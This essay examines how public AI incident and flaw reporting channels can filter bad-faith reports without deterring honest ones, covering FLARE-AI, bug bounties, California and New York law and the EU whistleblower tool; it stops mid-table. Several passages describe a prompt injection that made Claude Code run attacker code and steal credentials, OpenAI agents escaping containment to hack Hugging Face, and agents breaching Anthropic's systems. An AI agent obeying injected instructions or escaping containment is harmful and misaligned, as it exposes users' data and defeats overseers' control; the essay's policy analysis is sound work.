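# Public AI incident reporting channels: filtering bad-faith reports without deterring honest ones

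## What public AI incident channels are and who uses them

Public AI incident reporting channels let people outside an AI company, or insiders who go outside it, report that an AI system has caused harm or could cause it. Developers, security organisations, independent databases and governments all run such channels. They exist because companies cannot see every failure of their own systems. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. The paper adds that some harms with diffuse effects come to light only if somebody affected reports them. But a channel open to everyone also receives mistaken, junk and dishonest reports, and any check on these may turn away or deter people with something true to report.

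### The path of a report

In 2026 security researchers examined Anthropic's Claude Code, Google's Gemini CLI and OpenAI's Codex, three AI coding agents that write and run software with little supervision. According to eSecurity Planet's *Black Hat 2026*, the researchers showed that an attacker could hide instructions for Claude Code in a GitHub issue, a comment posted to a software project. Claude Code would then run the attacker's code, which could read files and steal login credentials.

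Anthropic's standing form for such discoveries is on HackerOne, a platform that manages security reports for other companies. The sender must fill in five fields, according to a count of the fields on this and similar forms in *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). The report then goes through triage, a first sorting by validity, urgency and destination, and if it passes, it goes to people who can fix the product. In this case, Anthropic issued several patches during the disclosure, then assigned the flaw a CVE number, which identifies it in a public catalogue so that security staff can refer to it by the same name. The findings became public at Black Hat, a security conference.

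Google and OpenAI have their own forms. The three vendors had shipped similar default settings, so the researchers had closely related findings to report to each. By Longpre and colleagues' counts, a sender who used all three companies' security forms would complete 17 or 18 required fields.

### Terms

A *flaw* is a condition or behaviour of an AI system that makes it possible to violate a safety, security or other policy, even if no harm has resulted. Safety engineers call a set of conditions that may lead to harm a *hazard*, and security specialists call much the same thing a *vulnerability*. An *AI incident* is an event in which an AI system caused harm or, under broader definitions, nearly did.

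*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) arranges these as stages. A hazard becomes a "situation" once the system meets an outside environment, and the situation may then lead to an event, either a near miss or a harm. In the coding-agent case, the weak default setting was the hazard, and running the agent on a project where strangers can post comments was the situation. A failed attempt to steal credentials would have been a near miss. The researchers reported the weak setting before any of that had to happen, which is the main advantage of accepting reports of flaws as well as incidents.

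Institutions disagree about whether an AI incident must involve actual harm. The AI Incident Database, a public repository, counts any "alleged harm or near harm event" that involves an AI system. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, counts only harm that has occurred, as does the EU's AI Act in its definition of a "serious incident". Sidhu and colleagues list the boundary between a near miss and an incident among the field's open problems. A true report of a real failure can therefore be in scope at one channel and out of scope at another.

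A *whistleblower* reports wrongdoing or danger that they discovered through their work. A *bug bounty* pays outsiders for valid reports of security flaws. A *vulnerability disclosure programme* offers a process for handling such reports but usually no payment.

### Kinds of channel

Developers' own forms are of two kinds. OpenAI has one for general users to report content that breaks its policies and another, on the bug bounty platform Bugcrowd, for security researchers. Anthropic and Google also have security forms, and 0DIN, run by the software organisation Mozilla, takes reports of flaws in any vendor's AI. These programmes often have a narrow scope. Google's reward programme, for example, accepts three of the four kinds of prompt attack that Google distinguishes, and complaints about a model's output go elsewhere.

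Security coordinators act as intermediaries between people who find flaws and the vendors of the affected products. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University has long done this for ordinary software. The US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, and the non-profit MITRE run related channels. A coordinator is most useful when one flaw affects several companies, because it can contact all of them.

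Incident databases collect cases for the public record. Wei and Heim describe the three best-known, the AI Incident Database, AIAAIC and AVID, as crowdsourced, meaning that they invite submissions from anyone, filter them, and publish the result. The AI Incident Database gathers reports that have appeared in news media, so journalists have already done some checking before its editors begin. This helps guard against invented incidents with little extra work for the editors, but it is weaker at catching harms that no journalist has covered. The database also keeps a leaderboard of contributors to encourage more submissions. Wei and Heim note that most of its top contributors come from civil society rather than from industry or government.

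Longpre and colleagues compared twelve of these systems, most of them as they stood in the second half of 2025.

| System | Covers | Anonymous reports | Required fields | All fields | Coordinates with other bodies | Route to public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (HackerOne) | Own systems | Yes | 5 | 9–20 | Yes | Yes |
| Google (AI reward programme) | Own systems | No | 8–9 | 10–12 | Yes | Yes |
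| OpenAI (content form) | Own systems | No | 6–9 | 12–15 | No | No |
| OpenAI (Bugcrowd) | Own systems | No | 4 | 7 | Yes | Yes |
| CERT Coordination Center | Any | Yes | 13 | 23–29 | Yes | Yes |
| CISA | Any | No | 18–20 | 28–45 | Yes | No |
| MITRE ATLAS | Any | No | 15 | 53 | Yes | No |
| AVID | Any | No | 6 | 13–19 | No | Yes |
| 0DIN (Mozilla) | Any | No | 9 | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| AI Incident Database | Any | Yes | 7 | 19 | No | Yes |
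| AIAAIC | Any | No | 9 | 10 | No | Yes |
| OECD framework | Any | No | 7 | 29 | Yes | Yes |

Three of the twelve channels allow anonymous reports, nine have a route to public disclosure and eight coordinate with other organisations. Their forms have between 7 and 53 fields, but the difference in effort is smaller than that range suggests because most of MITRE's fields are optional. The number of required fields ranges from 4 to 20. The OECD's entry is a reporting framework that some governments use among themselves, and is not yet a public channel.

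OpenAI's content form is the only one of the four developer forms meant for ordinary users, and the only one that doesn't offer anonymity, coordination or a path to publication. A security researcher who reports to OpenAI through Bugcrowd gets two of the three.

Many people never reach these forms. AI researchers told Longpre and colleagues that they had not known about the OpenAI and Anthropic routes, and even fewer knew about the coordinators. Some post their findings on social media instead.

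### FLARE-AI

Longpre and colleagues built FLARE-AI (Flaw Reporting for AI) to let a sender write one report and send it to everyone concerned. They consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, CISA and HackerOne. The list has no category for ordinary users or people harmed by AI systems.

The sender first answers three yes/no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. A yes to the third stops the process and brings up directions to the proper authorities, because possessing or sending such material can be a crime. The other two answers sort the report into one of four types (real-world incident, security incident, vulnerability or hazard) and determine which later questions appear. Six fields are required and up to thirty are available, a compromise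 between reporters, who wanted short forms, and recipients, who wanted the exact model, version and means of access.

How a report is sorted depends on the sender's judgement. In the sample report that Longpre and colleagues print, a researcher describes extracting part of the internal weights of OpenAI models through their public interface. The report is marked "yes" for real-world harm, though a stricter reader might have called the flaw a vulnerability because the researcher discovered it by testing.

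Contact details are optional. An appendix lists a "reporter identifier" among the core required fields, but elsewhere Longpre and colleagues describe such identifiers as one-way hashes, which are scrambled codes that do not reveal the original data. Contact details can be optional while an identifier is required if a pseudonym is enough. Senders can also download the finished report and deliver it themselves, in which case FLARE-AI keeps no copy.

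If senders want their report delivered, the software suggests recipients based on their answers. It suggests the developer of any model they name, CERT for a security flaw, and the incident databases for harm that has already happened. The sender then chooses among them. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, CERT specialists review the reports they receive and, where warranted, arrange disclosure with the affected companies, issue a CVE number and publish a note about the flaw.

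The tool was still a demonstration when it was released on 1 July 2026. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) wrote in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that it delivered reports only to a few organisations that had agreed to take them. Nobody has yet measured whether it increases reporting or speeds up triage, questions that Longpre and colleagues leave to future work.

Longpre and colleagues offer little against spam. Security researchers they consulted warned that near-identical reports with small changes of wording could flood the system, and suggested software that detects similarity of meaning rather than exact copies. That would help with floods, but it would miss a single invented report that resembles no other. The software also needs earlier reports for comparison, which FLARE-AI by design does not store, so each recipient would have to run the check. Longpre and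 colleagues acknowledge that "dissemination mechanisms could be abused without proper access controls", and they point to voluntary use and the lack of central storage as partial safeguards, though neither does much to stop someone determined to file a false report.

The tool is useful because it makes reporting to many organisations easy, but this also exposes it to abuse. Zhu and colleagues estimate that reporting one flaw to a dozen organisations by hand could take a day or more, which discourages both honest and dishonest people. Suppose each recipient spends 20 minutes on a false report. With the tool, sending it to twelve companies instead of one raises the staff time wasted from 20 minutes to four hours, for hardly any extra effort by the sender.

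### Channels that the law requires

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, covers developers of the most capable general-purpose models, which it calls frontier models. The law, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, requires the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) to set up a mechanism through which a developer "or a member of the public" can report a critical safety incident. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page links to a portal where both groups can file confidentially. A report includes the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain statement, and whether the incident involved a company's internal use of a model.

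In California, a developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours to a suitable authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Members of the public may report incidents but don't have to. The state office that receives these reports "shall" review those from developers and "may" review those from the public, so it can legally leave a public report unread. From 1 January 2027 it must also publish anonymised yearly figures, but only on incidents it has reviewed, so it need not disclose how many public reports it set aside. Individual reports are exempt from the state's public records law, which protects senders but makes the office's choices harder to check. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) treats the triage of incident information as one of the design choices that California still has to get right.

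The threshold is high. A critical safety incident means one of four things:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls, outside a test designed to elicit it, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

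In 2026 OpenAI agents broke out of containment and hacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Pho reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026) that California considered the event below the threshold. The state's attorney general later sued OpenAI over the hack, according to LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026). A member of the public who had reported the hack through the portal would have had to explain why it qualified. On the state's reading that explanation would have been wrong, even though the report was true and the event was serious enough for a lawsuit. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) includes recommendations for wider incident reporting, but they were still proposals as of November 2026.

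New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its wording on public reports, which IRMI quotes, matches California's, including the four parts. The governor signed the final version in March 2026, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will write the detailed rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Developers will have less time to report incidents than in California. Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*, which predates the final amendment, gives the deadline as 72 hours. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law that includes incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

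In November 2025, the European Union's AI Office opened a separate channel for insiders, a whistleblower tool for people with a professional connection to an AI provider. These include employees, contractors, shareholders and board members (Pingen, 2026, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). They can stay anonymous even while answering follow-up questions through a secure inbox, according to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* page. Digital Watch's *EU unveils AI whistleblower tool* gave August 2026 as the start date for legal protection, so for the first months anonymity was their main protection against retaliation.

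Everyone else uses a complaints form. The European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* page states that complainants must identify themselves and give contact details. The form excludes complaints under Articles 53 to 55 of the AI Act, which contain the main duties of companies that provide general-purpose models, so a person harmed by a chatbot may well have to complain elsewhere. Companies must themselves report serious incidents under Article 73, within 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days for a death and 15 days otherwise.

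Wei and Heim offer seven dimensions for comparing such arrangements, derived from incident reporting in nine industries, including aviation, nuclear power and medicine. They leave whistleblowing out of their analysis, but the dimensions fit the EU tool well enough.

| Dimension | Options | California's portal, for the public | EU whistleblower tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Safety learning or accountability | Some of both: yearly figures, possible referral to other authorities | Accountability for breaches of the AI Act |
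| Senders and recipients | Users, victims, third parties, companies, employees, governments | Anyone, to the Office of Emergency Services | People professionally connected to a provider, to the AI Office |
| Type of incident | Safety, rights or security | Catastrophic safety and security events | Any breach within the AI Office's remit |
| Level of risk | Hazard, situation, near miss or harm | Mostly harm, plus dangerous deception by a model | A breach, with or without harm |
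| Enforcement of reporting | Voluntary or mandatory | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Anonymity | Open, confidential or anonymous | Confidential | Anonymous if the sender wishes |
| Action after the report | Sharing, disclosure, audit or regulatory action | Review at the state's discretion | Follow-up and possible enforcement |

The first dimension, a system's goal, limits the choices on the rest. Wei and Heim argue that few systems achieve both learning and accountability, because people who expect a fine will not volunteer what they know. They suggest separate systems for different goals and for different groups of people who report. The US Federal Aviation Administration runs at least eight voluntary reporting programmes for different aviation workers. In a study of aircraft collisions with wildlife, reports from air traffic staff made up 7% of the agency's database and added detail to another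 7% that other sources had also reported.

### Who sends reports

Most AI channels have no such division of labour. The same form may receive reports from a professional security researcher, a passer-by who saw something odd, a person denied a loan, and an engineer at the company responsible.

The researcher can usually supply steps to reproduce the flaw, files reports often enough to build a record, and may want to be credited by name. The passer-by may have a screenshot but doesn't know which version of the model produced it; FLARE-AI gained an "unknown" option for such cases. People harmed by a system know the consequences far better than the cause. They may report only once, and by then the company may have changed the model, so nobody can reproduce the failure. The engineer may have the best evidence, but it is in documents that only a handful of colleagues have seen, so attaching them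 could reveal who sent the report.

The engineer also has the most to lose, and legal protection is uneven. SB 53 gives "covered employees" a separate reporting route under California's labour code, but Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. An insider who falls outside the definition can still use the public portal as a member of the public, but the state might not review the report.

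A filter that looks neutral on the form will therefore affect these people very differently. If the form requires steps to reproduce the problem, the researcher spends an extra hour on it, but the person denied a loan may be unable to report at all. Requiring contact details could end the engineer's career, though it does the researcher no harm. If staff first read reports from people with a proven track record, the researcher's report goes to the front of the queue, and the other three wait because they have no track record.

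## What counts as a bad-faith report

People who run open channels use the word "spam" for four different things. Take a report which claims that a chatbot has revealed a stranger's medical records:

- It may be a deliberate falsehood. The sender invented the leak and edited a screenshot to support it.
- The sender may be indifferent to the truth. They asked an AI model to list likely privacy flaws, tried none of them, and submitted the list in the hope of a reward.
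- It may be an honest error. The chatbot made up a patient, and the sender took the details for a real person's.
- It may be true but unwanted, because somebody reported the same leak last week, because the leak is trivial, or because the channel doesn't cover privacy.

A *bad-faith report* is one whose sender knows it is false or does not care whether it is true. An *invalid report* is one the recipient closes as wrong, out of scope or unproven, whatever the sender intended.

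Indifference is the hardest of the four to define. The bug bounty platform Bugcrowd coined the word "sloptimism" for reports that people generate quickly and hopefully, trusting an AI model more than the evidence. The sender may half believe such a report, but acts in bad faith by skipping a check they could easily have made. Failing to test an attack shows indifference in a security researcher who could have run it, but not in a member of the public who has no means of testing the system.

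Duplicate reports are becoming more common for innocent reasons. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) describes a rising rate of rediscovery, because when one AI model can find a bug, another is increasingly likely to find it too. The policy covers flaws that Anthropic finds in other people's software. From January 2027, the company will give vendors 30 days instead of 90 to fix serious flaws before it publishes them, since it no longer expects a flaw to stay private for months. By that reasoning, a duplicate has some value to the recipient, because if two honest people have found a flaw, an attacker may have found it too.

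### Validity and intent

A recipient can read a report, examine its evidence, check the sender's record and try to reproduce the failure, but none of this reveals what the sender believed. A liar's edited screenshot may even look more convincing than an honest user's vague description. Filters therefore sort reports by validity, and any resulting penalty affects people who made honest mistakes as well as those who acted in bad faith.

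Suppose a channel receives 1,000 reports: 50 lies, 350 false reports that their senders never checked, 400 honest mistakes and 200 true reports. Staff correctly close the 800 false reports and wrongly close 20 of the true ones because they can't reproduce the failure. If every closed report lowers its sender's standing, 420 of the 820 penalties, or 51%, fall on people who acted in good faith. Better triage could spare the 20 people whose reports were true, but not the 400 who made honest mistakes, because their reports would still be correctly closed as false.

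A sender's conduct sometimes reveals intent. A forged log is good evidence of a lie, and a person who files reports faster than anyone could test them is probably not testing them. But these signs identify a minority of senders, and channel operators who want to punish bad faith have to look for the signs specifically instead of counting closed reports.

### Three tests of good faith

Whistleblower law has dealt with bad-faith reports for longer than AI channels have, and it offers three tests. *Honest belief* requires only that the sender thought the report was true. *Reasonable grounds* also requires that someone with the same information could sensibly have thought so. *Proper motive* depends on why the sender reported, such as to protect other people or to settle a score. A user who concludes from one slow reply that a foreign government is reading their chats meets the honest belief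 test but not the reasonable grounds test.

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), known as the Whistleblower Directive, protects people from retaliation if, when they reported, they had "reasonable grounds to believe" that their information was true and fell within the Directive's scope. Its explanatory recitals add that people keep this protection if they make an honest mistake, or if they lack positive evidence but raise a reasonable concern. The recitals exclude unsubstantiated rumours and hearsay.

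Penalties have a different threshold. Article 23 requires member states to penalise people who knowingly report false information. Laws against false complaints about police usually require the same knowledge. This leaves a wide range of people who get no protection from the Directive but face no penalty under Article 23. It includes those who sincerely believe something unreasonable, and usually those who don't care whether their report is false, because not caring differs from knowing.

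The Directive also separates how authorities handle a report from how they treat its sender. Member states may let authorities close a report as clearly minor, and the sender keeps any protection they had. Authorities may likewise close repetitive reports that add nothing meaningful to a concluded case, and may deal with serious breaches first when too many reports arrive. If they close a report as minor or repetitive, they must send the sender the decision and the reasons for it. A public AI channel could copy these rules without having to judge anyone's sincerity.

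Article 87 of the AI Act extended the Directive to breaches of that Act. Until that protection began in August 2026, an insider at an AI company had to show that the breach also fell under an area already on the Directive's list, such as product safety, consumer protection or data privacy. The Directive covers only people who learned of a breach through work. According to its recitals, "citizen bystanders" need no protection against retaliation because they don't depend on the company for their living. That reasoning is less convincing for an independent researcher whose work requires an account that the AI company can close.

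California's SB 53 sets two standards for employee reports. It forbids developers of frontier models to retaliate against a covered employee who has "reasonable cause to believe" that the information they report reveals either a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The largest developers must also run an anonymous internal channel for covered employees who believe "in good faith" that such a problem exists, which is closer to a test of honest belief. An engineer with a sincere but thinly supported worry can use the internal channel, but can't be sure of protection if managers work out who wrote the report.

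A covered employee is someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The protection covers reports to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, and people inside the company with authority over the employee or the problem. It does not cover reports to the state office that runs the public portal, so an engineer who used the portal would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects employees who report suspected lawbreaking to a government agency.

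According to *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025), reasonable cause is also the typical test in other US states with whistleblower laws. But an employee who reports in good faith is not protected if the law doesn't cover the subject of the report. Although forty-four states protect employees from dismissal for disclosures in the public interest, courts there have required the employee to identify a violation of a specific statute. Wilson and colleagues point out that much of what worries AI employees breaks no law.

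### Why the law stopped asking about motive

Britain once made whistleblower protection depend on motive. Its 1998 whistleblowing law protected only disclosures made "in good faith", and in *Street v Derbyshire Unemployed Workers' Centre* (2004) the Court of Appeal interpreted this as a test of motive. The employee had reasonably believed her allegations, but she lost because she had made them out of personal antagonism. Parliament removed the condition in 2013. An employee must now reasonably believe that the disclosure is in the public interest, and a tribunal that finds bad faith can cut compensation by up to 25%. The EU's 2019 Directive went further, stating in its recitals that motives are "irrelevant" to protection.

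The main reason for the change is that a dangerous fault is just as dangerous when a spiteful person reports it. Motives are also mixed in most cases. An employee who has spent months raising a problem and met hostility will resent the managers, so under a motive test a company could weaken a report by treating the employee badly. The test also shifts the hearing from the fault to the employee's character. And because employees can't predict how a tribunal will judge their motives, they have a reason to keep quiet.

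Some channels recruit self-interested people. US securities law offers whistleblowers money for original information that leads to successful enforcement, and bug bounties pay people for reporting flaws. A bounty programme would have few participants if it excluded people who report out of self-interest.

There is still a serious case for asking about motive. A company could file 200 true but trivial reports against a competitor just before a product launch. Each report would pass the tests of honest belief and reasonable grounds, so the recipient could identify the campaign as abuse only by considering motive. An employee who expects to be dismissed for poor work might report a minor breach to gain legal protection. Motive also affects credibility. A sender who profits from alarm has a reason to exaggerate and omit facts, which matters most when the recipient cannot reproduce the failure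 and has to rely on the sender's word.

Other rules can deal with much of this without judging the sender's motive. An authority that can close minor and repetitive reports does not need to know why a competitor sent them. The European Union's recitals require a close link between the report and the bad treatment, so an employer may still dismiss someone who has filed a report if their work is poor. They also let member states send purely personal disputes to a different procedure. A sender's hostility can still make a report less credible, which is a reason to check its claims more carefully, but not to refuse to read it. An AI channel could ask senders to declare conflicts of interest, as scientific journals do, and use the answer only to decide what to verify.

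### The Cathedral dispute

In October 2026, a months-old security firm, Cathedral, disclosed that its AI agents had found a way into Anthropic's internal business systems in under 12 hours. The firm had worked under Anthropic's programme for outside security researchers. Chowdhary (2026), in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*, reports that the agents got in through third-party software for administration, sales, personnel and IT. According to Cathedral's draft report, they reached salary details, meeting transcripts and messages about Anthropic's advanced models.

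Anthropic confirmed access to a limited set of systems. It said the agents had not reached customer conversations, source code or model weights, and that its own monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it. It disputed most of the rest. 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese account of the *Washington Post*'s reporting, lists three complaints: that Cathedral overstated the national security implications, did not fully follow the bounty programme's rules, and did not truthfully disclose everything it had done inside the systems. Cathedral replied that it had kept its access to data to the absolute minimum, in line with good practice in security research.

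The central claim was true. Anthropic closed the exposed routes and disabled the affected software until the suppliers confirmed repairs. Alex Stamos, a security executive at the AI company Cognition who reviewed the draft for the *Post*, thought the problem was significant and said Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better.

A motive test would have counted against this report, because Cathedral sells AI security tools to companies and the US government, and an alarming discovery at a famous laboratory is good advertising. Tangermann (2026) notes in *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* that investors already valued the firm at $1.4 billion and at least three federal agencies had hired it. Anthropic, meanwhile, has an interest in making the intrusion look small. No outside body has settled how severe it was, so neither company's estimate deserves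 much weight. In any case, overstating severity is bad faith only if the sender knows the claim is exaggerated or doesn't care whether it is.

The alleged breach of the rules concerns how Cathedral obtained its information, not whether it was accurate. If the allegation is right, Anthropic would have grounds to refuse a reward or bar the firm from further testing, but it would still need to fix the vulnerability. The alleged gaps in disclosure come closest to bad faith. Even if every sentence in a report is true, it can mislead if the sender deliberately omits some of the systems they entered, because the recipient won't know to check those systems for damage. The EU's Directive would not cover a dispute like this one, but it similarly denies protection to people who knowingly report "misleading" information.

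Good faith is easier to judge claim by claim than for a whole report. Recipients could make this simpler by asking separately what happened, how serious the sender thinks it is, and what the sender did to find out.

### Reports written with AI

Cathedral's discovery came from AI agents and was real, but many machine-written reports describe problems that are not. During three weeks in early 2026, Bugcrowd's triage queue grew by 334%, almost entirely because of low-quality submissions. Open-source projects such as curl, a tool for transferring data, had similar floods. Bugcrowd's explanation is that a polished security report used to be some evidence of work, because writing a convincing one required somebody to understand the code, reproduce the problem and explain its impact. An AI model can now produce a polished report with almost no effort, while checking it takes as much work as before.

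Banning AI-written reports would be a poor remedy. Bugcrowd argues against it because detection software wrongly flags too many human authors and because some of the best research now uses AI. In channels that serve the general public, a ban would also first silence people who write poorly in the channel's language and may use a chatbot to translate or tidy an accurate account.

Whether a report is in bad faith depends more on whether the recipient agreed to receive it than on whether a person or a machine wrote it. *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers* (Kovacs, 2026) describes OSS Scanner, a service that sends machine-written reports, which no person has reviewed, to open-source projects that have asked for them. Anthropic exempts these findings from its new publication deadlines and agrees on a pace with a project's maintainers before sending a large volume. The recipients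 know what they are getting and can plan for it. Sending the same reports unannounced to a volunteer, as though someone had verified each one, would be an abuse.

### Five test reports

We can compare defences against bad faith using five hypothetical reports. A defence works well if it gives each report the right outcome. A *false rejection* occurs when a filter turns away a legitimate report, here any of the first four except the mistaken one.

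| Test report | Accurate? | Honest belief | Reasonable grounds | Proper motive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Company employee with confidential evidence | Yes | Pass | Pass | Possibly mixed |
| 2. Speaker of a small language | Yes | Pass | Pass, if the assessor understands the harm | Pass |
| 3. Sincere but mistaken user | No | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| 4. Hostile rival | Yes | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| 5. Sender of hundreds of machine-written reports | A few are | Fail | Fail | Fail |

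Tests of honest belief and reasonable grounds both single out the mass sender as acting in bad faith. Also requiring a proper motive would add only one more clear case, the rival, whose report is accurate.

**Report 1.** An engineer at an AI company files their first and only report, which says that managers released a model after an internal test showed it giving dangerous help with a weapon. The proof is a test log that six people have seen. Someone outside the company should read the report promptly, keep the engineer's identity secret, and not insist on the log at the start. No outsider can reproduce the test, and attaching the log would narrow the suspects to six. According to Wilson and colleagues, the federal exemption for whistleblowers who reveal trade secrets covers disclosure to government officials or a lawyer, but not to the press or the public, so this evidence should not go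 in a public database.

**Report 2.** A woman whose language has 40,000 speakers reports that a health chatbot misreads a local idiom. The phrase means that the speaker wants to die, but the chatbot interprets it as tiredness and recommends an early night. Staff who put the conversation through translation software see a harmless exchange. They should keep the report open until somebody who knows the language has read it, then treat it as urgent. A "reasonable grounds" test gives her little help if the person applying it doesn't understand the idiom, and she may be the only one who ever reports the problem.

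**Report 3.** A man reports that a chatbot has stolen his home address from a private database. He had typed the address himself in an earlier conversation, and the chatbot's memory feature had stored it. Staff should close the report and explain what happened, but they shouldn't count it against him, because his conclusion was reasonable given what he could see and his next report may be right. If fifty people make the same mistake, the company probably needs to explain the memory feature better.

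**Report 4.** A competitor sends a company a working demonstration that its AI shopping assistant can be tricked into revealing customers' orders. The competitor has timed the report to spoil a product launch and calls the flaw catastrophic. The company should accept the demonstration and fix the flaw as fast as it would for a friendly sender, because customers are exposed whatever the competitor's motive. It should judge the severity itself. If the competitor copied real customers' data for the demonstration, the company can pursue that separately.

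**Report 5.** One account submits 400 machine-written reports in a weekend. Eight describe real flaws, though the sender doesn't know which. At 20 minutes each, reading them all would take 133 hours, or nearly 17 hours for each real flaw. Staff should stop the flow, ask the sender to resubmit only what they have tested, and suspend the account if the mass submissions continue. Some real flaws may go unread for a while, but reading everything would delay the other four reports by more than three working weeks if one person handled the queue. The sender also has an easy remedy, because staff should still read a tested report from the same account.

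## What a chilling effect is and what it costs a channel

All five test reports reached the channel. Other people with equally good evidence never file, perhaps because the channel's own defences deter them. A *chilling effect* is the loss of legitimate reports because people fear consequences that were meant for others or that may fall on them by mistake.

The term "chilling effect" comes from US free speech law. *Measuring the Chilling Effect* (Canes-Wrone and Dorf, 2015) traces it to a 1952 Supreme Court case about a loyalty oath for public employees, in which Justice Felix Frankfurter warned that such oaths make teachers timid. *Fear, Risk and the First Amendment* (Schauer, 1978) gave the first full account of how the effect works. Lawyers still treat that account as the leading theory, according to *Understanding Chilling Effects* (Penney, 2022).

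Schauer distinguished "benign" deterrence, in which a law discourages what it forbids, from "invidious" chilling, in which it also discourages what it allows. Suppose a channel suspends anyone who submits a forged log. The rule is meant to deter forgers, but it also chills legitimate reporting if someone with a genuine log stays away because they can't prove it is genuine.

### Schauer's argument

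Schauer called the theory a "branch of decision theory", the study of how people choose under uncertainty. The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Courts make mistakes. They sometimes punish lawful acts and sometimes excuse unlawful ones.
2. People know this, and the rules are often unclear, so even someone who acts lawfully can't rule out punishment.
3. Some people therefore give up lawful acts to avoid the risk.
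4. Losing a legitimate act is worse than tolerating an illegitimate one.
5. Lawmakers should therefore write rules that err towards leaving people unpunished.

The Supreme Court considered the chilling effect in *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), a case about threatening messages. *Chill*, a 2026 article in the *Texas Law Review*, recounts that Justice Elena Kagan listed three fears that silence lawful speakers: they may be unsure whether their words are lawful, expect the legal system to err, or worry about legal costs. People who report AI incidents have similar worries. They may not know whether the channel accepts reports of near misses, they may doubt that staff can reproduce the failure, and they may not want months of follow-up questions.

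The Court responded by requiring prosecutors to prove that the speaker was at least reckless, and it accepted that some people who make real threats would escape because nobody could prove what they were thinking. Kendrick, in *Speech, intent, and the chilling effect*, describes the similar protection that US libel law gives to honest false statements as "strategic". The false statements have no value of their own, but protecting them encourages people who are unsure of their facts to say more true things. In the same way, a channel that never penalises the man who thought a chatbot had stolen his address also protects the next user, who may be just as unsure but correct.

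Penney disputes the premise that people weigh risks before they act. Psychological experiments show that people often don't calculate costs and benefits, and many don't know the law well enough to try. Studies of criminal punishment mostly find that its deterrent effect is modest or negligible. In Penney's alternative theory, people who are uncertain or feel watched conform to what they take to be the social norm. *Book review* (Chen, 2026) lists the four causes of chilling in Penney's later book: observation, uncertainty, personalisation and power. Rewriting a channel's penalty rules would do little to encourage an engineer who has never read them but has noticed that nobody on the team has ever reported anything outside the company.

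Still, penalties seem to affect conduct they don't cover. Canes-Wrone and Dorf compared US states over more than two decades and found that laws against late-term abortions also reduced lawful abortions in roughly the month before the cut-off. The effect remained after they controlled for public opinion and the number of providers. Their data can't show whether doctors calculated the risk or followed their colleagues, but in either case a channel operator has reason to worry that penalties for bad-faith reports would also deter honest ones.

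### When a lost report is the smaller harm

The premise that losing a legitimate act is worse than tolerating an illegitimate one is a value judgement. Schauer based it on the "transcendent value" of free speech. *Chill* adds that speech benefits listeners and society as well as the speaker, so others lose something whenever a speaker keeps quiet. At least this argument also applies to incident reports, since one person's report of a flaw can protect every user of the product.

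But a channel has limited staff, so a false report takes time they could have spent on a true one, whereas a foolish pamphlet doesn't usually prevent anyone from reading a wise one. Reading the mass sender's whole batch, for instance, would have delayed the warning about the health chatbot for weeks. Tolerating bad reports can therefore cause the channel to miss good ones, and the operator has to weigh that loss against the good reports that filtering would deter.

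The comparison depends on how valuable the lost report was. The 17 hours of reading behind each real flaw in that batch would be worth spending to find a flaw that exposes customers' orders, but not to find that a chatbot misstates a shop's opening hours. They also wouldn't be worth spending on a flaw that three other people have already reported, unless the duplicate adds new evidence.

False reports can harm people outside the channel too. A database that publishes an invented accusation may damage a small company or a named engineer, and a developer that acts on one may withdraw a tool people depend on. In the abstract of *Fear and Free Speech* (2025), reproduced on LexBlog, Norton makes the related point that people who fear for their safety because of a hostile speaker also speak less. If rivals can flood a researcher's employer with false complaints, tolerating those complaints may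 silence the researcher.

Schauer's premise is most convincing when the harm is severe and few people could report it, as with the engineer's test log and the misread idiom, and least convincing for minor flaws that many people will notice. A channel can therefore tolerate more junk in a category such as "risk to life" than in its general queue, as long as staff quickly check whether each report belongs there.

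### Other reasons for silence

Fear of a misdirected penalty is only one reason why a channel may receive few reports, and the remedies differ.

| Reason | Example | What would help |
|---|---|---|
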